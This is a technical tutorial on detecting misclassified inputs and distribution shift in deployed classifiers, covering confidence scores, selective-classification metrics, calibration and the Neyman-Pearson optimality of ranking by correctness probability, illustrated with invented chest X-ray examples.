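# Detecting Misclassifications and Distribution Shift in Deployed Classifiers

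## What a detector has to catch and how it is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Misclassification detection tries to find the wrong labels without access to the true ones. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those the classifier learned from, and shift detection looks for a change in the inputs as a whole. Detection is most needed where nobody checks each label by hand, because decisions are then based on any wrong labels that aren't flagged.

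Suppose a hospital has trained a neural network to sort chest X-rays into three classes (healthy, pneumonia, and fluid around the lungs), and a second hospital with different scanners and patients starts using it. Such changes commonly cause problems for real networks. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs so that the scanner, the patients' sex or the rate of disease differed from the reference data, and then tried to detect the difference.

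The network processes an image layer by layer. Just before the final layer it holds a vector of numbers, the image's *features*, and two images with nearby features are images that the network treats as alike. The final layer converts the features into one raw score per class, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The *softmax* function then makes these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

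With logits of 4 for pneumonia, 2 for fluid and 1 for healthy, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the predicted label is pneumonia. The largest probability, 0.84, is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). The gap between the two largest logits, here 2, is the *margin score*.

The formula does not guarantee that an MSP of 0.84 means an 84% chance that the label is right. Because the exponential grows fast, raising the top logit from 4 to 5 increases the MSP from 0.84 to 0.94. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits, and its MSP averaged 91%.

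### Errors, foreign inputs and changed streams

Some errors happen because an image is hard to classify, even though it resembles the training data. For example, a network may predict "healthy" for a patient with early pneumonia because the shadow is faint, even if it trained on similar patients and the same kind of scanner. To catch these errors, a detector needs an estimate of the *correctness probability* $\eta(x)$, the true probability that the predicted label is right given the input $x$.

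A detector may also have to catch foreign inputs, such as a knee X-ray sent by mistake or an X-ray from a patient with tuberculosis, which is not on the network's list. The task is then to decide whether the image came from the distribution that produced the training data (*in-distribution*) or from another (*out-of-distribution*, OOD). This is separate from whether the label is correct. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner is OOD, but the network may still label it correctly, and it mislabels the faint shadow even though that image is in-distribution. Uncertainty about the label is also not evidence that an input is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

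Some changes can't be detected from any single image. When the share of pneumonia patients doubles in winter, each X-ray still looks like one the network has seen before. Only a statistical comparison of a batch of recent inputs with a batch of reference inputs can detect such a change. Roschewitz and colleagues found that changes in disease rates were easiest to detect in the classifier's outputs, and changes of scanner in features. On mammograms, with 250 exams in the new batch, a test on outputs caught 25% of the scanner changes, while tests on features caught at least 80%, unless the features came from a network with random weights.

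In 1957 C. K. Chow, at the office-machine maker Burroughs, worked out how a device reading printed characters on business documents should reject ambiguous ones to make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. His second paper, in 1970, restated the rule as rejecting an input when the largest of the true class probabilities, given that input, is below a threshold. Chow noted that the machine would also reject some characters it would have read correctly. Both papers are in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) treated novel data as a source of error in routine use and measured the novelty of inputs to a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel used one score, the MSP, to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. The survey *A Unified Survey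 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the now usual way of testing it, which uses images from another existing dataset as the out-of-distribution inputs.

### Kinds of shift, and whether they do harm

A classifier's accuracy is the average of $\eta(x)$ over the inputs it receives:

$$\text{accuracy} = \int p(x)\,\eta(x)\,dx$$

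where $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs. A shift can therefore lower accuracy by moving inputs to places where $\eta$ is low, or by changing $\eta$ itself.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. A change of scanner is the standard medical case. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that learned to recognize cats from photographs and is then given paintings of cats. Since neither the classifier nor the relation changes, $\eta(x)$ stays the same, and only the weights in the average change. Suppose the X-ray network is right on 96% of images from scanner A and 80% from scanner B. Its accuracy is 94.4% in a hospital where A takes nine images in ten, and 86.4% in one where B takes six in ten. But if only the ratio of women to men changes, and the network reads images of both equally well, accuracy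 stays the same however large the change.

*Semantic shift* means that inputs appear whose true class is not among the labels. For the tuberculosis patient, $\eta(x)$ is zero because none of the network's labels is correct. If such patients make up 5% of the stream and accuracy on everyone else is 94%, overall accuracy drops to 89.3%. The only way to avoid these errors is to reject the images. Researchers call such inputs *near* OOD when the new class resembles the old ones, as tuberculosis resembles pneumonia on an X-ray, and *far* OOD when it does not, as with the knee.

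In *label shift* the class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Accuracy is an average over classes, weighted by their proportions, so it can change too. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 80% of ill ones. Its accuracy is 93.5% when 10% of patients are ill and 89% when 40% are. If it instead classified 90% of each group correctly, its accuracy would be 90% at either rate, but the reliability of a diagnosis of illness would still change. If all its mistakes confuse healthy patients with ill ones, such a diagnosis is right half the time when 10% of patients are ill and 86% of the time when 40% are. The same output for the same image therefore warrants a different degree of trust, so $\eta(x)$ has changed, which cannot happen under covariate shift.

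Real shifts often combine several kinds of change, and a remedy for one kind can make another worse. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's outputs for a new disease rate may make its probabilities much worse if the real cause was a new scanner. The practical category for someone running the system is *harmful shift*, a change that raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the move to a hospital that relies on scanner B is harmful and the change in the ratio of women to men is not, though a sensitive enough test would detect both.

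### From a score to a decision

Nearly every method for single inputs computes a score $s(x)$, which is higher when the prediction seems more trustworthy. It accepts the prediction if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise flags the input, in this case for a radiologist. The detector can err by rejecting a good prediction, which wastes the radiologist's time, or by accepting a bad one, which nobody then checks. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Only a better score can reduce both, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the best possible score.

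*Coverage* is the fraction of inputs on which the detector accepts the prediction. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(s(x) \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge \tau)$$

The risk can also be the average of a loss that measures something other than whether each prediction is right or wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other losses because accuracy is often a poor measure when some classes are rare.

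Here are ten invented predictions from the X-ray network, sorted by MSP. The image with logits 4, 2 and 1 is the sixth. The last two columns give coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's MSP.

| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0/1 = 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0/2 = 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 0.3 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 0.92 | right | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
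| 0.90 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 0.84 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 0.77 | wrong | 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 0.62 | right | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

Without a detector, the error rate is 30%. A threshold of 0.80 accepts five of the seven correct predictions and one of the three wrong ones, so coverage is 0.6 and selective risk is about 17%. A stricter threshold does not always reduce the risk. At 0.94, the detector accepts only three predictions, and the risk doubles to 33% because one of them is wrong despite its high confidence.

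To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of good cases accepted against the share of bad cases accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random good case scores higher than a random bad one, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The mistake at 0.95 has two right predictions above it, the one at 0.77 has five and the one at 0.55 has all seven. So 14 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The same method works for OOD detection, with in-distribution inputs as the good cases and OOD inputs as the bad ones.

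AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be misleading as a probability and still work as a detector. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an average MSP of 80% on the images their network misclassified. But the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 93%, because the MSP on correctly classified images tended to be even higher.

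*FPR95* is the share of bad cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of good cases pass. With only seven good predictions, all seven must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold falls to 0.62, two of the three mistakes also pass, and FPR95 is 67%. In practice, ten predictions are far too few for this measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method called ODIN and reported as its headline result that ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% for the MSP to 4.3%.

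AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common the bad cases are. If each of the three mistakes appeared ten times, neither number would change, but the selective risk at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 17% to 67%, because there would be ten accepted mistakes and five correct predictions. That difference matters to a hospital, and the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage, reflects it. The *AURC* is the area under this curve, and lower is better. On a finite sample, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it as the plain average of the selective risks at the $n$ levels of coverage, which gives 0.201 for the last column of the table. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) instead joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range from $1/n$ to 1, which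 would give 0.206.

A mistake near the top of the ranking weighs heavily in this average because it counts at every later level of coverage. The mistake at 0.95 contributes 0.143 of the 0.201, while the one at 0.55 contributes 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive.

The AURC also mixes the quality of the score with the quality of the classifier. Rejecting inputs in random order leaves the risk at the overall error rate whatever the coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in setting up its baseline. So a classifier with 5% errors and a completely uninformative score has an AURC of 0.05, far better than 0.201. When two models are equally accurate the problem disappears: *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that one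 model's curve then dominates the other's in the AUROC's plot exactly when it dominates in the risk-coverage plot. For models of unequal accuracy there is the *normalised AURC*, which Heng and Soh write as

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*}$$

where $R$ is the error rate at full coverage and $\text{AURC}^*$ belongs to an oracle that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. For the ten predictions the oracle's risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.7, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which averages 0.065. The normalised value is (0.201 − 0.065)/(0.300 − 0.065), or 0.58. Zero would match the oracle and one is what random rejection achieves.

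Even the best possible score may not reach zero, because the oracle ranks predictions by whether they are correct, while a real score is computed from the input alone. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists this among the reasons that selective classifiers fall short of the oracle. When the input does not determine the label, even a ranking by the true $\eta(x)$ places some mistakes above some correct answers. If $\eta$ were 0.7 for every X-ray, no function of the image could beat random rejection on average.

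### What a stated confidence can mean

The measures so far use the order of the scores, or the errors on either side of a threshold. Calibration concerns their values. A classifier has *calibration by score level* if, among all inputs to which it gives confidence $t$, a fraction $t$ are classified correctly:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s(x) = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

When the MSP is the confidence, *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) defines this as top-label calibration. It covers only the predicted class, so the smaller probabilities may still be inaccurate.

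The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If the table is split at 0.80, the upper six predictions have an average confidence of 0.928 and an accuracy of 0.833, a gap of 0.095. The lower four have an average confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.16. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.121, and the network is overconfident in both bins. The ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. With one prediction per bin, it rises to 0.333, mostly because the accuracy of a single prediction is either 0 or 1 and can't match a confidence such as 0.84.

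*Pointwise calibration* is a much stronger condition, requiring that $s(x) = \eta(x)$ at every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two conditions with a cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people. 60% of them have cancer, so the model is calibrated at that level. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is wrong for every person in the group.

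With enough labelled X-rays, a hospital can estimate calibration at each score level. It cannot measure pointwise calibration directly, because each image normally has one label, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a partial check that divides inputs with the same confidence level into regions of feature space and compares how often the classifier is right in each. Differences between regions give a lower bound on how far the stated confidences are from the true probabilities, but the check does not detect variation within a region.

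## The best possible test for a classifier's errors

For each input, an error detector chooses between the hypotheses that the predicted label is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_{\text{correct}}(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ the density of those it mislabels. The *likelihood ratio* at $x$ is $p_{\text{correct}}(x) / p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, implies that no other function of the input is a better score for detecting errors.

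The table sorts 1,000 invented X-rays into four kinds. The network labels 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly.

| Kind of image | Right | Wrong | Share of all right | Share of all wrong | Likelihood ratio | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 400 | 20 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.95 |
| Tilted | 240 | 40 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Faint | 120 | 60 | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Blurred | 40 | 80 | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.33 |

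Suppose the hospital is willing to reject 20% of the correct predictions. Rejecting all faint and blurred images reaches this limit and catches 70% of the mistakes. Rejecting the blurred images and half of the tilted ones reaches the same limit but catches only 50%. The best plan first rejects the kind of image with the lowest likelihood ratio, because this catches the most mistakes per correct prediction lost.

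Let $A$ be the region of inputs on which a detector accepts the prediction. Its false rejection rate $\alpha(A)$ is the share of correct predictions that fall outside $A$, and its false acceptance rate $\beta(A)$ is the share of wrong predictions that fall inside. Let $A^*$ be the region where the likelihood ratio is at least some threshold $\gamma > 0$. According to the lemma, any region $A$ with $\alpha(A) \le \alpha(A^*)$ has $\beta(A) \ge \beta(A^*)$.

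The proof takes one inequality. Write $1_A(x)$ for the function that equals 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside. Then

$$\int \big(1_{A^*}(x) - 1_A(x)\big)\big(p_{\text{correct}}(x) - \gamma\, p_{\text{wrong}}(x)\big)\,dx \;\ge\; 0$$

because the two factors never have opposite signs. Inside $A^*$ neither is negative, and outside $A^*$ neither is positive. Multiplying out gives

$$\big(\alpha(A) - \alpha(A^*)\big) + \gamma\big(\beta(A) - \beta(A^*)\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

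If $A$ rejects no more correct predictions than $A^*$ does, the first bracket is zero or negative, so the second cannot be negative.

Because this holds at every threshold, the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC and the lowest possible FPR95. In practice, the two densities are unknown, but the lemma is useful because it identifies the quantity that a practical score should approximate.

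### The ratio depends only on the correctness probability

Estimating two densities over X-ray images would be very hard, but the ratio simplifies. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy and $p(x)$ the density of all inputs. There are two ways to write the density of inputs that equal $x$ and get a correct label. One starts from the correct predictions, which make up a fraction $a$ of the total. The other starts from all inputs and multiplies by the chance that the label is right:

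$$a\,p_{\text{correct}}(x) = \eta(x)\,p(x)$$

The same reasoning for mistakes gives

$$(1-a)\,p_{\text{wrong}}(x) = (1-\eta(x))\,p(x)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $p(x)$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} = \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} \cdot \frac{1-a}{a}$$

In the table, accuracy is 0.8, so the last factor is 0.25. For a sharp image, the odds of a correct label are 400/20 = 20. Multiplying by 0.25 gives the ratio of 5.

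The last factor is the same for every input, and $\eta/(1-\eta)$ increases with $\eta$, so ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by $\eta(x)$. Any strictly increasing function of $\eta$ works equally well, because a detector with an adjusted threshold accepts exactly the same inputs.

Because $p(x)$ cancels, it doesn't matter how common an input is. If the hospital receives three times as many faint images, accuracy drops to 76% and all four ratios rise by 23%, but their order stays the same. An unusual image deserves rejection only if the network is more likely to mislabel it. (OOD detection compares a different pair of densities and so has a different best test.)

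### Chow's rule and fixed coverage

Chow derived the same ranking by minimizing expected loss. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $\varepsilon$. Accepting the prediction for $x$ has an expected loss of $1-\eta(x)$, so accepting is better than rejecting whenever $\eta(x) > 1-\varepsilon$. If the loss from having a radiologist read an image is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the rule accepts sharp and tilted images and rejects the rest. The total loss is 60 for the accepted mistakes plus 300 × 0.2 for the rejections, or 120, compared with 200 without a detector. Rejecting the tilted images too would raise the total to 136.

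Chow's rule uses the largest of the true class probabilities, which equals $\eta(x)$ only when the classifier picks the most probable label. A trained network sometimes picks a different one. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.3 for healthy and 0.1 for fluid. If the network predicts "healthy", the largest probability is 0.6 but $\eta(x)$ is 0.3. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best detector for any fixed classifier thresholds that classifier's expected loss at $x$, which is $1-\eta(x)$ when every mistake counts equally.

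Few hospitals can quantify the harm of a missed pneumonia, but most know how many images their radiologists have time to read. That number fixes the coverage, and the aim is then to minimise selective risk at that coverage. The lemma fixes the false rejection rate instead, so we need one more step. Suppose some detector had the same coverage as the likelihood-ratio test but a lower selective risk. It would accept fewer wrong predictions and, because the coverage is the same, more correct ones. Both its error rates would then be lower than the test's, which the lemma rules out. The likelihood ratio therefore minimises selective risk at every coverage it can reach with a threshold.

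A hospital might instead limit selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that this problem has the same kind of solution, with a cut-off that may lie above the limit. With a limit of 10%, the best detector accepts all the sharp and tilted images, which together have an error rate of 60 in 700, or 8.6%. It also accepts about 43 of the 180 faint images, picked at random, although each has a 33% chance of a wrong label.

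The random choice is necessary here because many images share the same $\eta$. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) finds that, for arbitrary distributions, a fixed limit on rejections can require a random choice. A plain threshold is enough when it can meet the limit exactly, a result the paper credits to Chow (1957).

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also showed that the rejection rates alone determine the error rate. If a stricter threshold rejects an extra group of images that each have a one-third chance of error, the number of accepted mistakes falls by a third of the group's size. For the 180 faint images, that is 60 fewer mistakes, which the hospital can calculate without any true labels. But the calculation requires the true $\eta$. If the hospital uses a network's stated confidence instead, any error in that confidence carries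 over into the result.

Ranking by $\eta$ is best for reducing errors, but a different goal can call for a different ranking. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) split the chance of error into the part that even the best classifier could not avoid and the rest, which they call regret. For example, suppose an image has true label probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the network picks the first label. Its chance of error is 0.65, but no classifier could do better, so the regret is zero. On a second image, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the network picks the second label. The chance of error is lower, at 0.60, but 0.15 of it is regret. Chow's rule rejects the first image before the second, but a hospital that passes rejected images to a better classifier has more to gain from rejecting the second. Paplhám and colleagues prove that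 when both risk and regret must stay within limits, the best score is a weighted average of the unavoidable part and the regret.

### DOCTOR and the claim to a first

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, stated the likelihood-ratio test for classification errors five years before the most recent work on it. Their "most powerful discriminator" rejects an input when $p_{\text{wrong}}(x) > \gamma\, p_{\text{correct}}(x)$. They used Bayes' rule to rewrite this condition in terms of the chance of error, which gives

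$$\frac{1-\eta(x)}{\eta(x)} > \gamma \cdot \frac{1-a}{a}$$

They also calculated how well any detector can possibly do. For every region $A$,

$$\alpha(A) + \beta(A) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{2}\int \big|p_{\text{correct}}(x) - p_{\text{wrong}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

The term after the minus sign is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound holds because rejecting an input $x$ adds $p_{\text{correct}}(x)$ to the sum of the two error rates and accepting it adds $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$, so each input adds at least the smaller of the two. For the four kinds of X-ray, the smaller shares are 10%, 20%, 15% and 5%, so no detector that uses only the kind of image can bring the sum below 50%. Rejecting the faint and blurred images reaches 50%, with error rates of 20% and 30%.

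The bound holds with equality at $\gamma = 1$. By the rewritten condition, the detector then rejects every input with $\eta(x) < a$, meaning every input on which the network does worse than its own average. For a network with 95% accuracy, it rejects any image with more than a 5% chance of error. Few hospitals would choose such a strict threshold. The threshold is this strict because the sum of the two rates gives one percent of the correct predictions the same weight as one percent of the wrong ones, although there are 19 times as many correct ones.

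Since the true chance of error is unknown, Granese and colleagues replaced it with either one minus the MSP or a formula based on the sum of the squared softmax probabilities. They bounded the error this replacement can cause by $2\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the softmax probabilities are from the true ones. A network with nearly correct probabilities therefore has a nearly correct estimate of its chance of error, but the bound is too loose to certify a real detector. If a two-class network assigns 0.90 to a class whose true probability is 0.84, the estimate is off by 0.06, while the bound is 0.37.

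Heng and Soh (ICLR 2026) claim to introduce "for the first time" a Neyman-Pearson framework for selective classification. They don't cite *DOCTOR*, which had already defined the same test, and the ranking itself goes back to Chow. They can reasonably claim the explicit use of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but not the discovery of the optimal test. *DOCTOR* doesn't cite the lemma, and its proof covers only the sum of the two error rates, whereas the lemma gives the lowest false acceptance rate for each false rejection rate.

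More usefully, they used the lemma as a criterion for judging existing scores. A score is optimal if it is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, and they found assumptions under which this is true for the MSP, the margin score and two new scores based on distances between features.

### When the softmax gives the best ranking

The proof for the MSP assumes pointwise calibration, meaning that the MSP equals $\eta(x)$ at every input. The likelihood ratio is an increasing function of $\eta$, so ranking inputs by the MSP is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, and the lemma applies.

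The margin score needs a further assumption. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the two largest softmax probabilities and $r$ the sum of all the others. By the softmax formula, the difference between the two largest logits is the logarithm of $p_{(1)}/p_{(2)}$. Since $1 - p_{(1)} = p_{(2)} + r$,

$$z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \log\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}} = \log\frac{p_{(1)}}{1-p_{(1)}} + \log\!\left(1 + \frac{r}{p_{(2)}}\right)$$

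With two classes, $r$ is zero and the last term vanishes. Under pointwise calibration, the margin score is then $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$. This differs from the log-likelihood ratio only by a constant, so the margin score is exactly optimal.

With more classes, the second term varies from input to input. For the X-ray with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin of 2 consists of 1.69 from the first term and 0.31 from the second. The second term can reverse the order of two inputs. An image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has a margin of 1.10, and one with 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 has a margin of 0.65. If the probabilities are correct, the second prediction is more reliable, but the margin score ranks it lower.

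Heng and Soh therefore assume that $r$ is much smaller than $p_{(2)}$. They call the margin score optimal under this condition in their theorem but, more accurately, approximately optimal in their proof. They support the assumption by citing the high top-5 accuracy of modern networks, meaning that the true label is usually among the five most probable. This is weak support, because high top-5 accuracy doesn't determine how much probability goes to the third, fourth and fifth classes. Even if the assumption fails, the resulting error is limited. None of the remaining probabilities exceeds $p_{(2)}$, so with $K$ classes the extra term is at most $\log(K-1)$, and the margin score always correctly orders two inputs whose margins differ by more than that. This limit is 0.69 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

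Both proofs require only that the score rise whenever $\eta$ rises, which is a weaker condition than pointwise calibration. Suppose a network assigns confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 to three images whose true $\eta$ is 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The confidences are all much too high, but they rank the images correctly, so the detector works as well as one that uses the true $\eta$.

A ranking by confidence goes wrong when the errors in the confidences differ between inputs. Suppose the network's "healthy" predictions at a confidence of 0.90 are right 80% of the time, and its "pneumonia" predictions at 0.85 are right 90% of the time. A single threshold between the two confidences accepts the less reliable group and rejects the other. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the class probabilities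 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example, a threshold above 0.90 for "healthy" and one below 0.85 for "pneumonia" would reject the less reliable group and accept the other. Separate thresholds can't correct errors that differ between images with the same predicted label and confidence.

### When calibration holds only on average

Calibration by score level, the weaker condition, permits such errors. Suppose half the images show standing patients and half show patients lying in bed. The network is right on 95% of the first group and 65% of the second, but it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. Since 80% of its predictions are right overall, the network is perfectly calibrated by score level.

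Now the radiologists have time to read half of the images, so the detector must accept the predictions for the other half (50% coverage). All the scores are equal, so a detector that uses only the score must choose at random, and 20% of the predictions it accepts are wrong. A detector given $\eta$ would accept the predictions for standing patients, of which 5% are wrong. The AUROC is 0.50 for the score and 0.73 for $\eta$. If there are only two classes, the predicted label is already the more probable one in both groups, so changing the predicted labels would not reduce the error rate.

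What calibration by score level does guarantee is optimality among detectors that see nothing but the score. The derivation of the likelihood ratio works just as well with the score $s$ in place of the input. If a fraction $t$ of the predictions with score $t$ are right, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(s=t)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(s=t)} = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This ratio rises with $t$, so by the lemma the best use of the score is to threshold it. The score doesn't need to be exactly calibrated, as long as accuracy rises with it. No threshold can recover the information lost when the network reduced the image to one number.

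Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error *grouping loss*. It is one of three parts in a standard decomposition of the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. In the example this average is 0.16. Miscalibration contributes nothing, and the randomness of the outcomes, the average of $\eta(1-\eta)$, contributes 0.1375. The remaining 0.0225 is the grouping loss, which is the variance of $\eta$ among inputs with the same confidence. It equals $0.15^2$ because each group's $\eta$ is 0.15 away from the stated 0.80. Rabanser and Papernot measure the damage to the ranking more directly, by subtracting the average $\eta$ of the inputs actually accepted from the average $\eta$ of those the best detector would accept. At 50% coverage the difference is 0.95 − 0.80, or 0.15.

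Grouping loss also occurs in real networks. Perez-Lebel and colleagues took 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on images of the same kinds of objects depicted as paintings, toys and origami. Most had substantial grouping loss, which remained after the researchers corrected the calibration at each score level. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or none. Their check can miss finer differences, but the contrast suggests the problem is worse on unfamiliar inputs.

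*Multicalibration* lies between the two forms of calibration. It requires the confidence to match the accuracy within each of many subgroups as well as overall. The classifier in the X-ray example would fail this requirement if the subgroups included patients in bed. Rabanser and Papernot connect multicalibration to a practical check, which is to train a second model to predict from the input whether the classifier is right. If the second model predicts this better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. A second model that could recognise a bed in the image would easily beat the constant confidence of 0.80. If the second model does no better than the confidence, that is weaker evidence that the ranking can't be improved, because a more capable model might still succeed.

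### What each condition is worth after a shift

Covariate shift leaves $\eta(x)$ unchanged, so if the confidence equalled $\eta(x)$ at every input before the shift, it still does afterwards. The accuracy $a$ changes, but this affects only the constant in the likelihood ratio, so the MSP remains an optimal score.

Calibration by score level lacks this protection because it depends on the mix of inputs behind each score. On an intensive-care ward where 80% of patients are in bed, the network's accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 71%. The ranking can also become wrong. Suppose the network gives a confidence of 0.75 to images of children and is right on 75% of them. Accepting predictions at 0.80 before those at 0.75 was correct in the first hospital, but on the ward it puts the less reliable group first.

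Pointwise calibration protects against a shift only if it already holds at the inputs that become common afterward. A network may match $\eta$ closely on images from the scanner used for its training data and be far off on images from another scanner. Because the training data contain few or no images from the other scanner, calibration on the training distribution is no evidence of calibration on those images. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as they corrupted test images more severely. They also found a gap on tissue slides from a different hospital in Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset.

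Label shift changes $\eta$ itself, so after it even a pointwise calibrated confidence is wrong.

When an input belongs to a class outside the network's list, every label the network can predict is wrong, so $\eta$ is zero. The likelihood ratio is then also zero, so the best possible test rejects such inputs before all others. The MSP cannot reach zero, because softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed classes. With three classes, the MSP is always at least one third, whatever the image.

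New classes can also lower $\eta$ for patients whose disease is on the list. Suppose the label "pneumonia" used to be right for 90% of patients with a certain kind of shadow. If one in five patients with that shadow now has tuberculosis, the figure falls to 72%. The network's output for these images has not changed, so a confidence that was exactly right is now 18 percentage points too high.

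## Confidence scores from the classifier's outputs, and what calibration changes

The classifier's own outputs provide an estimate of $\eta(x)$ with no extra training and almost no extra computation. Researchers have built several scores from the same logits. The table shows these scores for two invented predictions from a classifier with twelve classes. Prediction A gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other nine almost zero. Prediction B gives one class 0.45 and each of the other eleven 0.05.

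| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | −0.86 | −2.01 |
| Sum of squares | $\sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.455 | 0.230 |
| Margin score | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | not determined | not determined |
| Energy score | $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | not determined | not determined |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the network's estimate of the chance that its label is right, and it gives the best possible ranking of predictions if that estimate is correct at every input. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share.

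The sum of squares, $g = \sum_k p_k^2$, comes from *DOCTOR*. It is the probability that a label drawn at random from the softmax probabilities matches the true label, if the true label follows the same probabilities. Granese and colleagues argue that $g$ uses all the probabilities and not only the largest. They show that when the probabilities are correct, the chance of error lies between $1-\sqrt{g}$ and $1-g$. For the X-ray with logits of 4, 2 and 1, that range is 0.15 to 0.27, while one minus the MSP gives the exact value, 0.16. The sum of squares can therefore improve on the MSP only when the probabilities are wrong.

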